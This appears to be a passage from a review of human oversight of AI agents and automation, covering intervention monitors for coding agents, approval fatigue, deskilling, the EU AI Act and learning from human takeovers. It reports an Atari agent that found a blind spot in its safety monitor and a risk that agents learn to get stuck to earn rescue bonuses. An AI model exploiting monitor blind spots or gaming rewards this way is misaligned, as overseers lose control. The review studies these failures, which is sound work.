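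A badly designed monitor can also get stuck calling for intervention. Modgil (2026), in *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing*, tested a monitor that estimated how frustrated a human would be in a coding agent's place and called for a pause when the estimate passed a set level. In all five runs, the estimate passed that level between actions 12 and 21 and stayed above it until the end. The monitor called for a pause at 39% to 80% of all actions, depending on the run. Modgil eventually found that the monitor had no way to register a recovery, after first thinking that the agents never recovered from their difficulties.

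### A monitor trained with hindsight

A monitor that acts before each command has to judge the command without seeing its result. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When and How to Intervene*, tried to make up for this in training. (They are a different team from the one behind *Failure as a Process*.) Their monitor, HiSentinel, checks each action that a coding agent proposes and chooses between three responses:

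- **Allow:** the action goes ahead.
- **Redirect:** HiSentinel holds back the action and tells the agent what to correct.
- **Pause:** the agent stops until a human supplies information, permission or a preference.

If the database agent is about to copy a table to the wrong server and the plan names the right one, a redirect is enough and no person needs to be involved. If nobody has told the agent which of two customer lists is current, it needs a pause so that a person can tell it.

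The researchers collected 6,923 decision points from recorded runs and used 5,680 for training and the rest for testing. GPT-5.5 labelled each point after seeing what happened next, judging whether the problem seriously threatened the task, whether the agent was already recovering, and what an intervention would have prevented. Human reviewers then checked 2,252 proposed interventions and rejected about a quarter. Most examples of when to pause came from real sessions in which an agent had asked its user a question. The researchers removed the question and the answer so that HiSentinel had to learn to recognise when a question was needed.

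They also used a larger "teacher" model. If $h_t$ is the run so far, $a_t$ is the proposed action and $f_t$ is the recorded future, the teacher estimates

$$p(\text{intervene} \mid h_t, a_t, f_t)$$

and HiSentinel learns to approximate this from $h_t$ and $a_t$ alone. It learns from the teacher only where the teacher was right and seeing the future had made it more confident in the right answer.

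The researchers tested HiSentinel on 50 ordinary coding tasks and 100 tasks with important details missing. The table gives the share of tasks each agent completed, using the larger of two versions of the monitor.

| Agent's model | Ordinary tasks, alone | Ordinary tasks, with HiSentinel | Missing details, alone | Missing details, with HiSentinel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | 30% | 44% | 23% | 33% |
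| Devstral | 20% | 30% | 19% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60% | 66% | 58% | 61% |

The largest gains were 14 and 10 percentage points. The 14-point gain, on the ordinary tasks, was a net gain of seven tasks. With HiSentinel, Qwen3-Coder solved eight tasks it had failed alone and failed one it had solved alone. If the monitor made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 4% of the time, so a real effect is likely, but its size is uncertain. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strongest of the three models, the gain was three tasks in each test, which could easily be chance.

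Hindsight seems to account for much of the improvement. With Qwen3-Coder, the completion rate on ordinary tasks was 34% without the teacher and 36% with a teacher that couldn't see what happened next. Both versions raised fewer false alarms than the full one but missed more errors. Zhao and colleagues explain that an agent can sometimes recognise a mistaken redirect and carry on, whereas a flawed action goes ahead if the monitor misses it. This argument is weaker for pauses, because every false alarm takes up a person's time.

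HiSentinel intervened 242 times in the 50 ordinary tasks with Qwen3-Coder. The researchers judged 109 of these interventions helpful, 106 neutral and 27 harmful. One helpful intervention stopped an edit that was meant to suppress a warning but would have had no effect. The agent then looked at the code again, moved the check to the right place and passed the tests. Monitoring raised the average number of tokens (units of text) processed per task by about half.

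The tests don't show how well HiSentinel works with people, because another language model played the human. That model had the missing details and answered only what the agent asked. Real users may be away or may not know the answer. The pause examples are also incomplete, because they come mostly from agents that did ask. When an agent should have asked but went ahead, the record contains no question.

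### Disagreement about when to step in

Training a monitor on labels assumes that careful annotators can agree on when to intervene. Modgil tested this on one run, in which a Claude agent took 56 actions to fix a bug in an astronomy program. Three trained annotators independently marked the actions at which someone should tell the agent to pause, reflect or clarify. Their shared instructions said that intervening should be the exception.

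They marked 8, 6 and 15 actions. All three never marked the same action, and two of them did so only six times. Modgil measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the observed disagreement $D_o$ with the disagreement $D_e$ expected by chance:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e} = 1 - \frac{0.2738}{0.2874} \approx 0.05$$

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Researchers usually want at least 0.667 before drawing even tentative conclusions. The annotators also disagreed about the kind of intervention, and one never called for a pause. Another first marked 53 of the 56 actions and had to start again with clearer instructions.

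If labels vary this much, a monitor trained on one person's labels mostly learns when that person would step in. A high score on more labels from the same source is then weak evidence that the monitor works well. HiSentinel's score for matching its test labels has this weakness, because GPT-5.5 supplied the labels for both training and testing. The human review of those labels also concentrated on proposed interventions, so it was less likely to find ones that GPT-5.5 should have proposed but didn't. The higher completion rates are better evidence, because tests of the finished code determined whether a task had succeeded.

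A single run with three annotators can't show how much people disagree in general, and this run may have been especially hard to label because the agent eventually fixed the bug without needing an intervention. The measure also counts marks on two neighbouring actions as disagreement, even if stepping in at either would have had the same effect. In *Failure as a Process*, annotators who knew that a run had failed agreed closely on where it went wrong. That may be easier to agree on than when they would have stepped in, which depends partly on how patient they are.

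Modgil suggests recording what share of many annotators would intervene at each action. That would describe people's preferences better, but a majority can still be wrong about what helps. A more direct label would be the difference an intervention makes:

$$\Delta_t = \Pr(\text{success} \mid \text{intervene at } t) - \Pr(\text{success} \mid \text{let the action run})$$

A recorded run shows the outcome of only one of these two choices. Researchers could estimate the outcomes of both by restarting the agent many times from a saved state, as Shen and colleagues did to find the point of no return. The restarts would take a lot of compute, but only during training, and the finished monitor could still be small and fast.

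### People and algorithms at Alibaba

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared interventions that people started with ones that algorithms started, in an experiment with 647 workers who answered customers of Alibaba's shopping site Taobao by text chat. From 15 to 31 August 2024, a randomly chosen 302 of them supervised an AI agent that handled routine chats, and continued to deal with other customers themselves. The other 345 handled all their chats without the agent. Workers took about 15 seconds on average to reply to a message, and a customer won't wait overnight, so a chat allows more time to intervene than driving does but less than a database migration.

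One algorithm called the worker when a customer's request went beyond what the agent could do, and another when the customer seemed frustrated or doubtful. Workers could also take over before either algorithm called them. Wang and colleagues matched each chat with a similar one that a worker in the other group had handled alone. The table shows how the agent's chats differed from their matches.

| What triggered the takeover | Chats | Length | Customers who came back about the same problem | Rating (out of 5) |
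|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm, for a technical problem | 4,879 | 21% longer | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Algorithm, for the customer's emotions | 954 | 50% longer | 6.0 percentage points more | 0.93 lower |
| The worker | 1,362 | 10% longer | 3.2 percentage points fewer | 0.52 lower |
| No takeover | 3,874 | 48% shorter | No clear difference | 0.86 lower |

(The paper gives 19%, 41%, 10% and 65% for the changes in length. It reads the coefficients of a logarithmic model directly as percentages, which is inaccurate for large changes, so the table converts them.)

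Takeovers that workers started went better than those after an emotional alert, but had worse ratings than those after a technical alert. The advantage over emotional alerts is clearer for repeat contacts, where the gap is more than three times its standard error, than for ratings. Few customers left a rating, and the gap of 0.40 points is only about 1.6 times its standard error, so it could be due to chance.

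Workers usually took over early in a chat, and technical alerts also tended to come early. Emotional alerts tended to come late, when the customer was already annoyed. Workers sent an average of 8.9 messages after an emotional alert, 9.9 after taking over on their own, and 10.0 after a technical alert. They also took less initiative in solving the problem after an emotional alert. Because their effort was about the same after their own takeovers as after technical alerts, Wang and colleagues conclude that early timing matters more than who starts the intervention.

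The experiment supports this conclusion less firmly than its size suggests. Alibaba assigned workers at random but did not randomize which chats received which trigger. The matching accounted for the customer's first message, the type of problem and the worker's record, but not for what happened later in the chat. Emotional alerts occur in chats where the customer has become frustrated, while the matched chats include many that went smoothly. Some of the lower ratings would therefore appear even if the alerts were perfectly timed. Workers may also have chosen to take over chats they thought they could save.

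The agent dates from 2024, so these effects may differ in size for current agents. The problem with the emotional alert is more general, because the alert depended on a sign that appears only after some of the harm has happened. An alert based on weaker signs, such as a customer repeating a question, would come sooner but raise more false alarms, and these workers were already handling about three chats at a time.

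## Whether the person is able to intervene well

Even a well-timed alert does little good if the person who gets it can't tell what is wrong or no longer knows how to fix it. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation itself tends to leave people in this position. The paper deals mainly with industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft.

### The ironies of automation

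The argument has five premises:

1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate. The operator gets what remains, which is mostly watching the system and taking over when it fails.
2. People lose skills they don't use. An operator who once ran the plant by hand may, after years of monitoring, set it swinging around its target. The operator then can't easily tell whether the swings come from the fault or from clumsy corrections.
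3. Someone who isn't controlling a process has only a thin picture of its current state. Bainbridge mentions operators who came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the plant was doing.
4. People can't watch for rare events for long. Citing experiments by Mackworth (1950), Bainbridge puts the limit at about half an hour when very little happens, even for highly motivated people. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because they can copy down readings without taking them in.
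5. When a person does have to take over, something is probably wrong with the process, so the job is harder than usual.

Operators therefore need to be more skilled and less busy than average when they have to intervene, but they are likely to be the opposite. Bainbridge describes this as a paradox in which automation gives the operator a task that only someone already in control of the process could do.

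If a company installs a computer because it makes faster and better decisions than people, no person can verify those decisions as they happen. The operator can only judge whether they look acceptable, and may not have a good basis for even that.

Both arguments are strongest when there are only seconds to act. Bainbridge concludes that people can be impressive problem solvers when they have time, but are less effective under time pressure. An engineer who takes over a paused database migration can spend an hour working out its state, so the problem described in the third premise leads to an hour's delay instead of an accident. The second premise still applies, because an hour with the log won't help someone who has forgotten how to repair a half-copied table. Bainbridge also worried that the automated plants of the time depended on former manual operators, whose skills later generations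 would never acquire. Engineers who learned database work before they had agents are in much the same position as those operators.

The argument about checking is weaker when a result is easier to check than to produce. An engineer can compare row counts in a few seconds without following any of the agent's decisions. But the row counts could match even if the agent had switched off the check on customers' orders, so the engineer still has to know what else to check.

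### Practice, simulators and spare attention

Bainbridge recommends training to counter lost skill. Operators could run the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator. A primitive simulator is enough to teach the basic behaviour of the process, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so operators also need practice in general strategies for unfamiliar problems. Simulators can also lack faults that people have anticipated, as at the Salem nuclear plant, where the simulator couldn't reproduce a stuck valve.

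Written procedures have the same gap. Operators have to notice when a procedure doesn't fit and work out what to do instead. Bainbridge finds it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on them for intelligence. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends the criticism to the whole human factors profession. It argues that training and procedures often treat variation in how people work as a liability, although few of them would work if people couldn't adapt.

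Training therefore weakens the second premise without removing it, and it has to supply more of the operators' practice as the system becomes more reliable. Operators who deal with frequent alarms get practice from their ordinary work. If the system almost never fails, they get practice only when someone pays for it, so the most reliable systems may need the most training.

Another objection is that automation frees people to think. Bainbridge cites studies that partly support this. In one, people controlled a single variable better by hand, but performed better with an autopilot in a more complex cockpit simulator. In another, pilots with an autopilot reported planning in more depth during aircraft emergencies, but in less depth when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal. The researchers attribute the difference to the autopilot taking over routine control in the emergencies but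 dealing with the problem itself in the abnormal conditions. If this carries over to the migration, an agent that copies tables while the engineer plans the switch to the new server would improve the engineer's grasp of the job, but one that also diagnoses every failure might weaken it.

Designers can also avoid the need for a takeover. Bainbridge advises shutting down automatically where doing so is simple and cheap. Nobody should build a plant that can fail within seconds if no reliable automatic response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

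### Attention, understanding, trust and skill

When someone fails to stop a machine's error, the cause may be any of four problems, which need different remedies.

| Problem | In the database migration | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Not watching | The engineer is answering email when the agent deletes a backup | A hold on deletions, or fewer and better-timed alerts |
| Not understanding | The engineer reads the command but can't tell what it will delete | A prompt that lists the affected tables and says whether anyone can restore them |
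| Trusting too much | The engineer has doubts about a command but assumes the agent has a good reason | The agent's record on similar commands |
| Losing skill | The engineer knows the copy is wrong but has forgotten how to repair it | Regular practice without the agent |

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) measured the first two among people who use software agents. It analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent run commands without asking. In 31, the prompt didn't show what the command would do. (Some reports must have involved both, since the two add up to more than 105.) One prompt asked for permission to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but can run anything in the script. The reports cover only cases that went wrong, so they don't show how often either problem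 leads to harm.

Better wording can't fix every prompt. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside the action. Exporting a list of customers to a folder is harmless if the file stays on the server, but not if an earlier command set up the folder to copy its contents to a public website. To catch this, the engineer has to know about both commands. The source of the engineer's knowledge also matters. Baum and Laux distinguish people who form a judgement independently of a system from people who form it through the system, and someone who has read only the agent's summary is in the second group.

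On trust, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites an experiment in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more likely to believe it was secure. Dissanayake and colleagues found similar overconfidence among people who had failed to fix hidden defects. Neither result fully isolates the effect of trust, because someone who doesn't understand a flaw also has no reason to doubt the code. A cleaner test would show people the same work and vary only what they believe about the system's reliability, as Lijo did with an AI reviewer.

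### Endoscopists with and without AI

The best-known measurement of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. AI tools can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before the centres introduced such a tool and the three months after.

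The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4%). The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. But that interval matches a calculation that treats every colonoscopy as independent. If some of the 19 doctors changed much more than others, the true uncertainty is wider.

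The study was observational, so the researchers recorded what happened without controlling who used AI or when. It can show that detection fell after AI arrived, but something else may have changed at the same time. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, mentions trends over time, seasonal variation and changes in the mix of patients as possibilities. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also warned against concluding that AI alone was the cause.

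HMP Global Learning Network reports that the odds of finding an adenoma were 3.6 times as high in patients aged 60 or over. After adjustment for age and other recorded factors, the odds were still 31% lower once the doctors had been exposed to AI. But adjustment can't account for differences that nobody recorded. The doctors used AI for only some patients in the second period, and if they tended to use it for those at higher risk, the remaining patients would have had fewer adenomas to find.

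Suppose, using made-up figures, that doctors find adenomas in 40% of high-risk patients and 16% of the others. The share of high-risk patients would then have to drop from about 52% to 27% to produce the whole fall. A change that large seems unlikely after adjustment for age and sex, but a smaller one could explain part of the fall. Comparing the results with those from centres that had no AI in the same months would account for seasons and general trends. Randomly assigning doctors to work with or without AI would account for more of the other possible explanations.

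*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such loss in Norway. The study followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The table gives the share of colonoscopies in which doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
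|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

For experienced doctors, the confidence interval for the odds ratio (after AI versus before) is 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish figure of 0.69 lies outside it, so a lasting loss of that size is unlikely among these doctors. But the Norwegian trial left out the smallest polyps, so the studies didn't measure quite the same thing. Its experienced doctors also did no better with AI, so they may never have relied on it.

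The timing also differed. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once the AI is gone. They also cite an eye-tracking study in which doctors' eyes moved around the screen less when AI was on. If the Polish doctors had got used to waiting for the AI to mark a spot, they had changed how they searched the screen and may not have forgotten how to recognise an adenoma. The fall would then be due more to attention than to skill, and avoiding switches between working with and without AI might matter more than practice sessions.

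### Approval fatigue

People who have to approve many harmless actions in a row tend to stop reading them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) calls this "approval fatigue". Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when short of time.

One consequence is that asking more often can make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a guard that asks a person five times with one that asks hundreds of times. The second gives the person more chances to stop a malicious action, but they may approve it out of habit. If $n$ is the number of requests, $E$ the number of wrong actions, $a(n)$ the share of those that the person is asked about and $q(n)$ the chance of catching each one, the person catches an average of

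$$E\,a(n)\,q(n)$$

As $n$ rises, $a(n)$ rises but $q(n)$ falls. Suppose again that 2 of the 400 commands in the migration are wrong. If the agent asks about the 20 riskiest, which on average include 80% of the wrong ones, and the engineer catches 70% of those, the engineer stops 1.12 errors. If the agent asks about all 400 and the engineer catches only 20%, the engineer stops 0.4. Asking about everything would be better only if the engineer still caught more than 56%. (All of these figures are made up, and nobody has a reliable curve for $q(n)$.)

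Wright, Aaron and colleagues (2018), in *Reduced Effectiveness of Interruptive Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts*, studied Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, which replaced its own patient record system with a commercial one, Epic, in 2015. Both systems warned doctors who prescribed two drugs that interact badly. After the change, alerts that interrupted the doctor rose from about 2 to 11 per 100 orders. The share of the most severe alerts that doctors accepted, by cancelling one of the drugs, fell from 100% to 8.4%.

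The old system's figure was 100% because it didn't allow doctors to prescribe the most dangerous combinations together. The new one let them override every warning, so the drop doesn't show that doctors became less attentive. Alerts of medium severity make a fairer comparison, because doctors could override them in both systems. Acceptance of these fell from 29.3% to 7.5%. This may be partly because the new system warned about less important interactions, but acceptance also fell for identical pairs of drugs. For the blood thinner warfarin and the antibiotic ciprofloxacin, it fell from 31.7% to 17.9%.

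The new system also showed its alerts later, when the doctor was about to sign the order, and let the doctor dismiss several with one click. In March 2016 the hospital hid the least severe alerts, which halved the number of interaction alerts, but acceptance of the most severe ones rose only from 9.1% to 12.7%. Wright and colleagues conclude that fatigue was real but that the design of the alerts probably mattered more.

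This test may understate fatigue. Doctors also got warnings about allergies, doses and other matters, and the total number of warnings fell only from about 35 to 28 per 100 orders. Doctors who have learned to distrust a system's warnings may also keep ignoring them after it improves. A low acceptance rate isn't necessarily bad, since the study didn't assess whether doctors were right to override the alerts or whether patients came to harm.

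The same design choices arise with software agents. A single "approve all" button can hide a deletion among twenty harmless reads, and a warning that comes after two hours of preparation is harder to heed than one at the start. Taking away the agent's permission to delete works like the old system's ban and doesn't depend on anyone's attention. But bans also have drawbacks. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review, mentions an alert that was nearly impossible to override and caused clinically important delays to treatment.

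### From approving to monitoring in Claude Code

People can escape approval fatigue by turning the prompts off. Claude Code asks before each action by default. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions.

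Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise. New users approve each action, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong. The rise in interruptions is good evidence that experienced users don't simply stop supervising, because someone who never looked would have little reason to interrupt.

The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence that people supervise as well as before. A user who approves each action can stop a bad one by refusing it, and so has less need to interrupt. If refusals aren't counted as interruptions, the total number of times people stopped Claude could have fallen even as interruptions rose. Many interruptions also have other purposes. Across all users, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, but 17% came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the person already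 had enough help to continue alone.

Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings push new users towards approval. The most experienced users are also unusual. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time the study appeared in February had averaged about five a day. People who distrusted the tool had probably stopped using it long before then, so the trend may partly reflect which users stayed.

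The two trends are also separate averages, so the extra interruptions could come mostly from users who still approve actions by hand, while those who turned approval off rarely look. The interruption rate within automatically approved sessions would help settle this, and the share of serious errors that users stopped in time would be even more useful.

The approval rate alone doesn't show whether a person can intervene well. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, puts the rate for Claude Code's permission prompts at 93%. A careful reviewer would also approve 93% of actions if 93% of them were fine, so the figure isn't enough to show rubber-stamping. Fewer interventions don't necessarily mean worse supervision either. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

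Some users probably monitor more skilfully and also check less. For a command that deletes a table in under a second, the difference hardly matters, because even an attentive person can't interrupt it in time. Turning approval off is reasonable there only if something else keeps the deletion from running immediately. Anthropic argues that regulators shouldn't require people to approve every action, since this would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the research on alerts supports it.

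### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act doesn't generally require a person to approve every action. Its Article 14 applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those that identify people remotely by their faces, and requires that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must supply the system in a way that enables its overseers, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

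- understand its relevant capacities and limits, and monitor it for signs of trouble
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it safely with a stop button or something similar

The list covers attention, understanding and trust, but does not directly cover keeping up skills. Article 26 comes closer by requiring the organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

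None of these duties applies yet. The rules for many high-risk systems were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed this to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III. The rules for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, which already had a later deadline, now apply from 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market when the rules take effect will generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly. But providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

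An inspector can easily check that a stop button exists and works, but checking that an overseer "remains aware" of automation bias is much harder, since a person can pass a course on the subject and still approve everything. A more direct test would be to plant known errors in the system's output and count how many the overseer catches. The planted errors would have to be rare, because Bainbridge warned that operators stop trusting a machine if its failure rate is artificially raised to keep them alert. At one error a month, collecting 30 results for a single overseer would take more than two years.

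## What a system learns from being interrupted and corrected

An intervention leaves a record of a situation that a person thought the system was handling badly, and often of what the person did instead. Developers can train the system on these records so that it needs less help next time, but the training can also teach it unintended behavior, such as avoiding places where people interrupt it.

Software agents usually don't learn this way while they work. If the engineer corrects one of the database agent's copy commands, the correction stays in the record of that run, and the underlying model changes only if its developer later trains on the record.

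### Why copying an expert isn't enough

The simplest way to train a system on human behaviour is to record an expert doing the task and train the system to choose the same action in each recorded situation. But in driving, for example, experts stay near the middle of their lane, so the recordings contain few examples of a car with two wheels on the verge. When the trained car makes a small steering error, it ends up in a position that is rare in the recordings, where it is more likely to make another error and move even further from the situations it was trained on.

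Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out how bad this can get. Suppose a task has $T$ steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and the system disagrees with the expert in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the situations that the expert meets. The system's total cost can then exceed the expert's by up to

$$T^2\varepsilon$$

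Task length counts twice because a longer task has more steps at which the first mistake can happen and more steps afterward that the mistake can spoil.

With 100 steps and one disagreement per 1,000 situations, the limit is $100^2 \times 0.001 = 10$. If the first mistake ruined every later step, the system would average 4.9 bad steps over 100 steps and 18.8 over 200, nearly four times as many.

Ross and colleagues' remedy is to let the system act and have the expert label the situations it gets itself into. Their algorithm, DAgger, first trains the system on the expert's own runs. The system then does the task, the expert gives the right action for each situation it reached, and the algorithm retrains it on all the data so far. This repeats for many rounds. If the system ends up disagreeing with the expert in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the situations that it meets itself, the extra cost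 is at most

$$uT\varepsilon$$

where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. With $u = 1$, the limit is 0.1 for 100 steps and 0.2 for 200. (The full guarantee for DAgger also has a constant term, and longer tasks need more rounds.)

The comparison slightly overstates DAgger's advantage, because $\varepsilon$ is measured over different situations in the two formulas. A disagreement rate of 1 in 1,000 is probably harder to reach in the odd situations that a half-trained system gets into than in those an expert gets into. The advantage also depends on $u$, so corrections help most with mistakes that an expert can recover from. An expert can steer a drifting car back within a few steps, so $u$ is small. If the database agent deletes the only copy of a table, no expert can recover it, so $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the limit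 is no better than before.

### Takeovers as training data

DAgger needs the expert to show how they would steer while they aren't fully in control of the car. The car either records the expert's steering without acting on it, or switches control at random between the expert and the system. In *HG-DAgger*, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argue that people steer worse under these conditions because the car seems to respond late and they overcorrect. In their version, the system drives until the expert judges the situation unsafe. The expert then takes over completely, brings the car back to safety and returns control. Only the expert's actions during these takeovers go into the new training data.

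Kelly and colleagues tested this on a two-lane road with stationary cars to weave between. Each system started with 10,000 recorded expert actions and got up to 2,000 more in each of five rounds. On a real car with simulated obstacles, the system trained by plain copying collided once and left the road six times. The DAgger system collided once and left the road once, and the HG-DAgger system did neither. Kelly and colleagues say they had too little data from the real car for firm conclusions, and a difference of one collision means almost nothing. The simulations gave the same ranking with more data.

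The timing of takeovers can also help to set the point at which a system should ask for help. Kelly and colleagues used several neural networks to drive a simulated car, and measured the system's uncertainty by how much the networks' answers differed. They recorded this uncertainty each time the expert took over and averaged the last quarter of the values to get a threshold. When they started the car in situations above the threshold, it had 12 times as many collisions per metre as when they started it below.

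Goecks (2020) found in *Human-in-the-Loop Methods for Data-Driven and Reinforcement Learning Systems* that combining demonstrations with interventions needed less data than traditional supervised learning. This method and Kelly and colleagues' both need people who can step in successfully. Kelly and colleagues warn against using theirs where the expert can't spot danger and react quickly. If most responses come too late, the records will contain few recoveries for the system to copy.

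### Blocked actions as training data

A system can learn from a blocked action what not to do, but not necessarily what to do instead. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) used blocked actions to protect agents learning Atari games by reinforcement learning, or trial and error from rewards. They slowed each game down, and a person watched every frame for about 4.5 hours. Whenever the agent chose an action that would cause what the researchers had defined as a catastrophe, the person blocked it, a safe action replaced it and the agent received a penalty.

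The researchers then trained a second network, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions. It took over from the person and never stopped watching.

| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | Result with the Blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | Shooting the agent's own barriers | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | Losing a life on level 1 | 0.0001 deaths per frame, down from 0.005 |

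Road Runner was harder because dying at the right moment let the agent repeat the first level and earn more points. An early Blocker stopped the usual ways of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found a spot in the top right corner of the screen where it could wait to be killed without the Blocker recognising the danger. By trying things at random and keeping whatever earned points, the agent was in effect searching for the monitor's blind spots, and it could do so without knowing that a monitor existed. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the 20,000 frames of training data, and the retrained Blocker cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

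Agents that received large penalties for catastrophic actions, but weren't blocked from taking them, kept causing catastrophes at a low rate. In Pong, this was because the network kept forgetting what it had learned. Even after the agent had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 30%. An agent that seems to have learned from its interruptions may therefore still need to be blocked from catastrophic actions.

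The human labour is the main obstacle. Saunders and colleagues estimate it as

$$C = t \times \rho \times N$$

where $t$ is the time a person needs per observation, $\rho$ is the number of observations per attempted catastrophe, and $N$ is the number of catastrophes that the Blocker needs as examples. In Pong, the figures were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, which gives 4.4 hours. Once an agent has learned to avoid the catastrophe, $\rho$ rises to about 100,000, and collecting the same 120 examples would take about 110 days. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which agents need a very long time to reach all the dangerous places, the estimate is at least a year.

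These figures are out of date, because a monitor such as HiSentinel starts from a language model that can already read commands, and it learned from a few thousand labelled decisions. But the better the agent, the longer someone still has to watch it to see a mistake, as the formula shows. One way around this is to let agents look for catastrophes in a simulation, where they cause no real harm.

### What people are reacting to

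To learn from a takeover, a system needs some assumption about why the person stepped in, and a natural one is that the system had just done something wrong. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption with eight people who supervised a simulated robot arm while it learned three tasks, for 24 training runs in all. The researchers separately trained a reference policy to estimate how close the robot was to success at any moment and how good each action was.

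Before a takeover, the robot's progress had levelled off or reversed, but its actions at the time of the takeover were hardly worse than its other actions. Suppose the arm nudges a can for 40 steps without grasping it, and the person takes over at step 41. Step 40 was no worse than step 15, but by then the person had seen enough steps without progress to intervene.

RLIF, an earlier method, penalises the states just before a takeover. In this example, it would wrongly mark only the last few nudges as the mistake and leave the first thirty unmarked. Reinforcement learning would spread some of the blame to the earlier nudges, because it passes value back from later states to earlier ones, but it would be correcting an error that the method's own labels introduced. RLIF would have a similar problem with coding agents, whose chances of success often decline gradually over many steps, as Shen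 and colleagues found.

Copying what the person did next is risky too. Human actions during takeovers led to routes about 3.2 times as long as the best one, compared with 1.9 times for ordinary demonstrations, according to the reference policy's estimate. About 30% of the takeovers left the robot further from success. Some people may have been following a different plan, such as grasping an object from the left when the robot had learned to grasp it from the right. The estimate also treats the reference policy as perfect, so it may underrate other good ways to do the task.

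Stalled progress is a better explanation than single bad actions for when people step in, but it still isn't a very good one. In data it hadn't been trained on, a model based on stalled progress predicted 61% of the takeovers, and only 17.5% of the takeovers it predicted happened. For a model based on single bad actions, the figures were 45% and 11%.

Q-OIL, the method from this study, treats a takeover as a hint about where to explore and gives the robot a small bonus $b$ for the steps that the person controlled. But a robot rewarded for being rescued could learn to get stuck. With $b = 0.5$ and later rewards discounted by 5% per step (a made-up rate), an action ten steps before the rescue would gain $0.5 \times 0.95^{10} \approx 0.3$ in estimated value.

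Q-OIL avoids this by keeping two estimates of an action's value. One learns only from the task's own reward $r$. The other includes the bonus, but takes the value of everything that follows from the first:

$$Q_{\text{task}} \leftarrow r + \gamma\,Q'_{\text{task}} \qquad Q_{\text{bonus}} \leftarrow r + b + \gamma\,Q'_{\text{task}}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount and $Q'_{\text{task}}$ is the value of the next step. The robot learns to choose its actions using $Q_{\text{bonus}}$, which counts the bonus only for the step that earned it. With a single estimate instead, the robot succeeded less often as the researchers raised the bonus.

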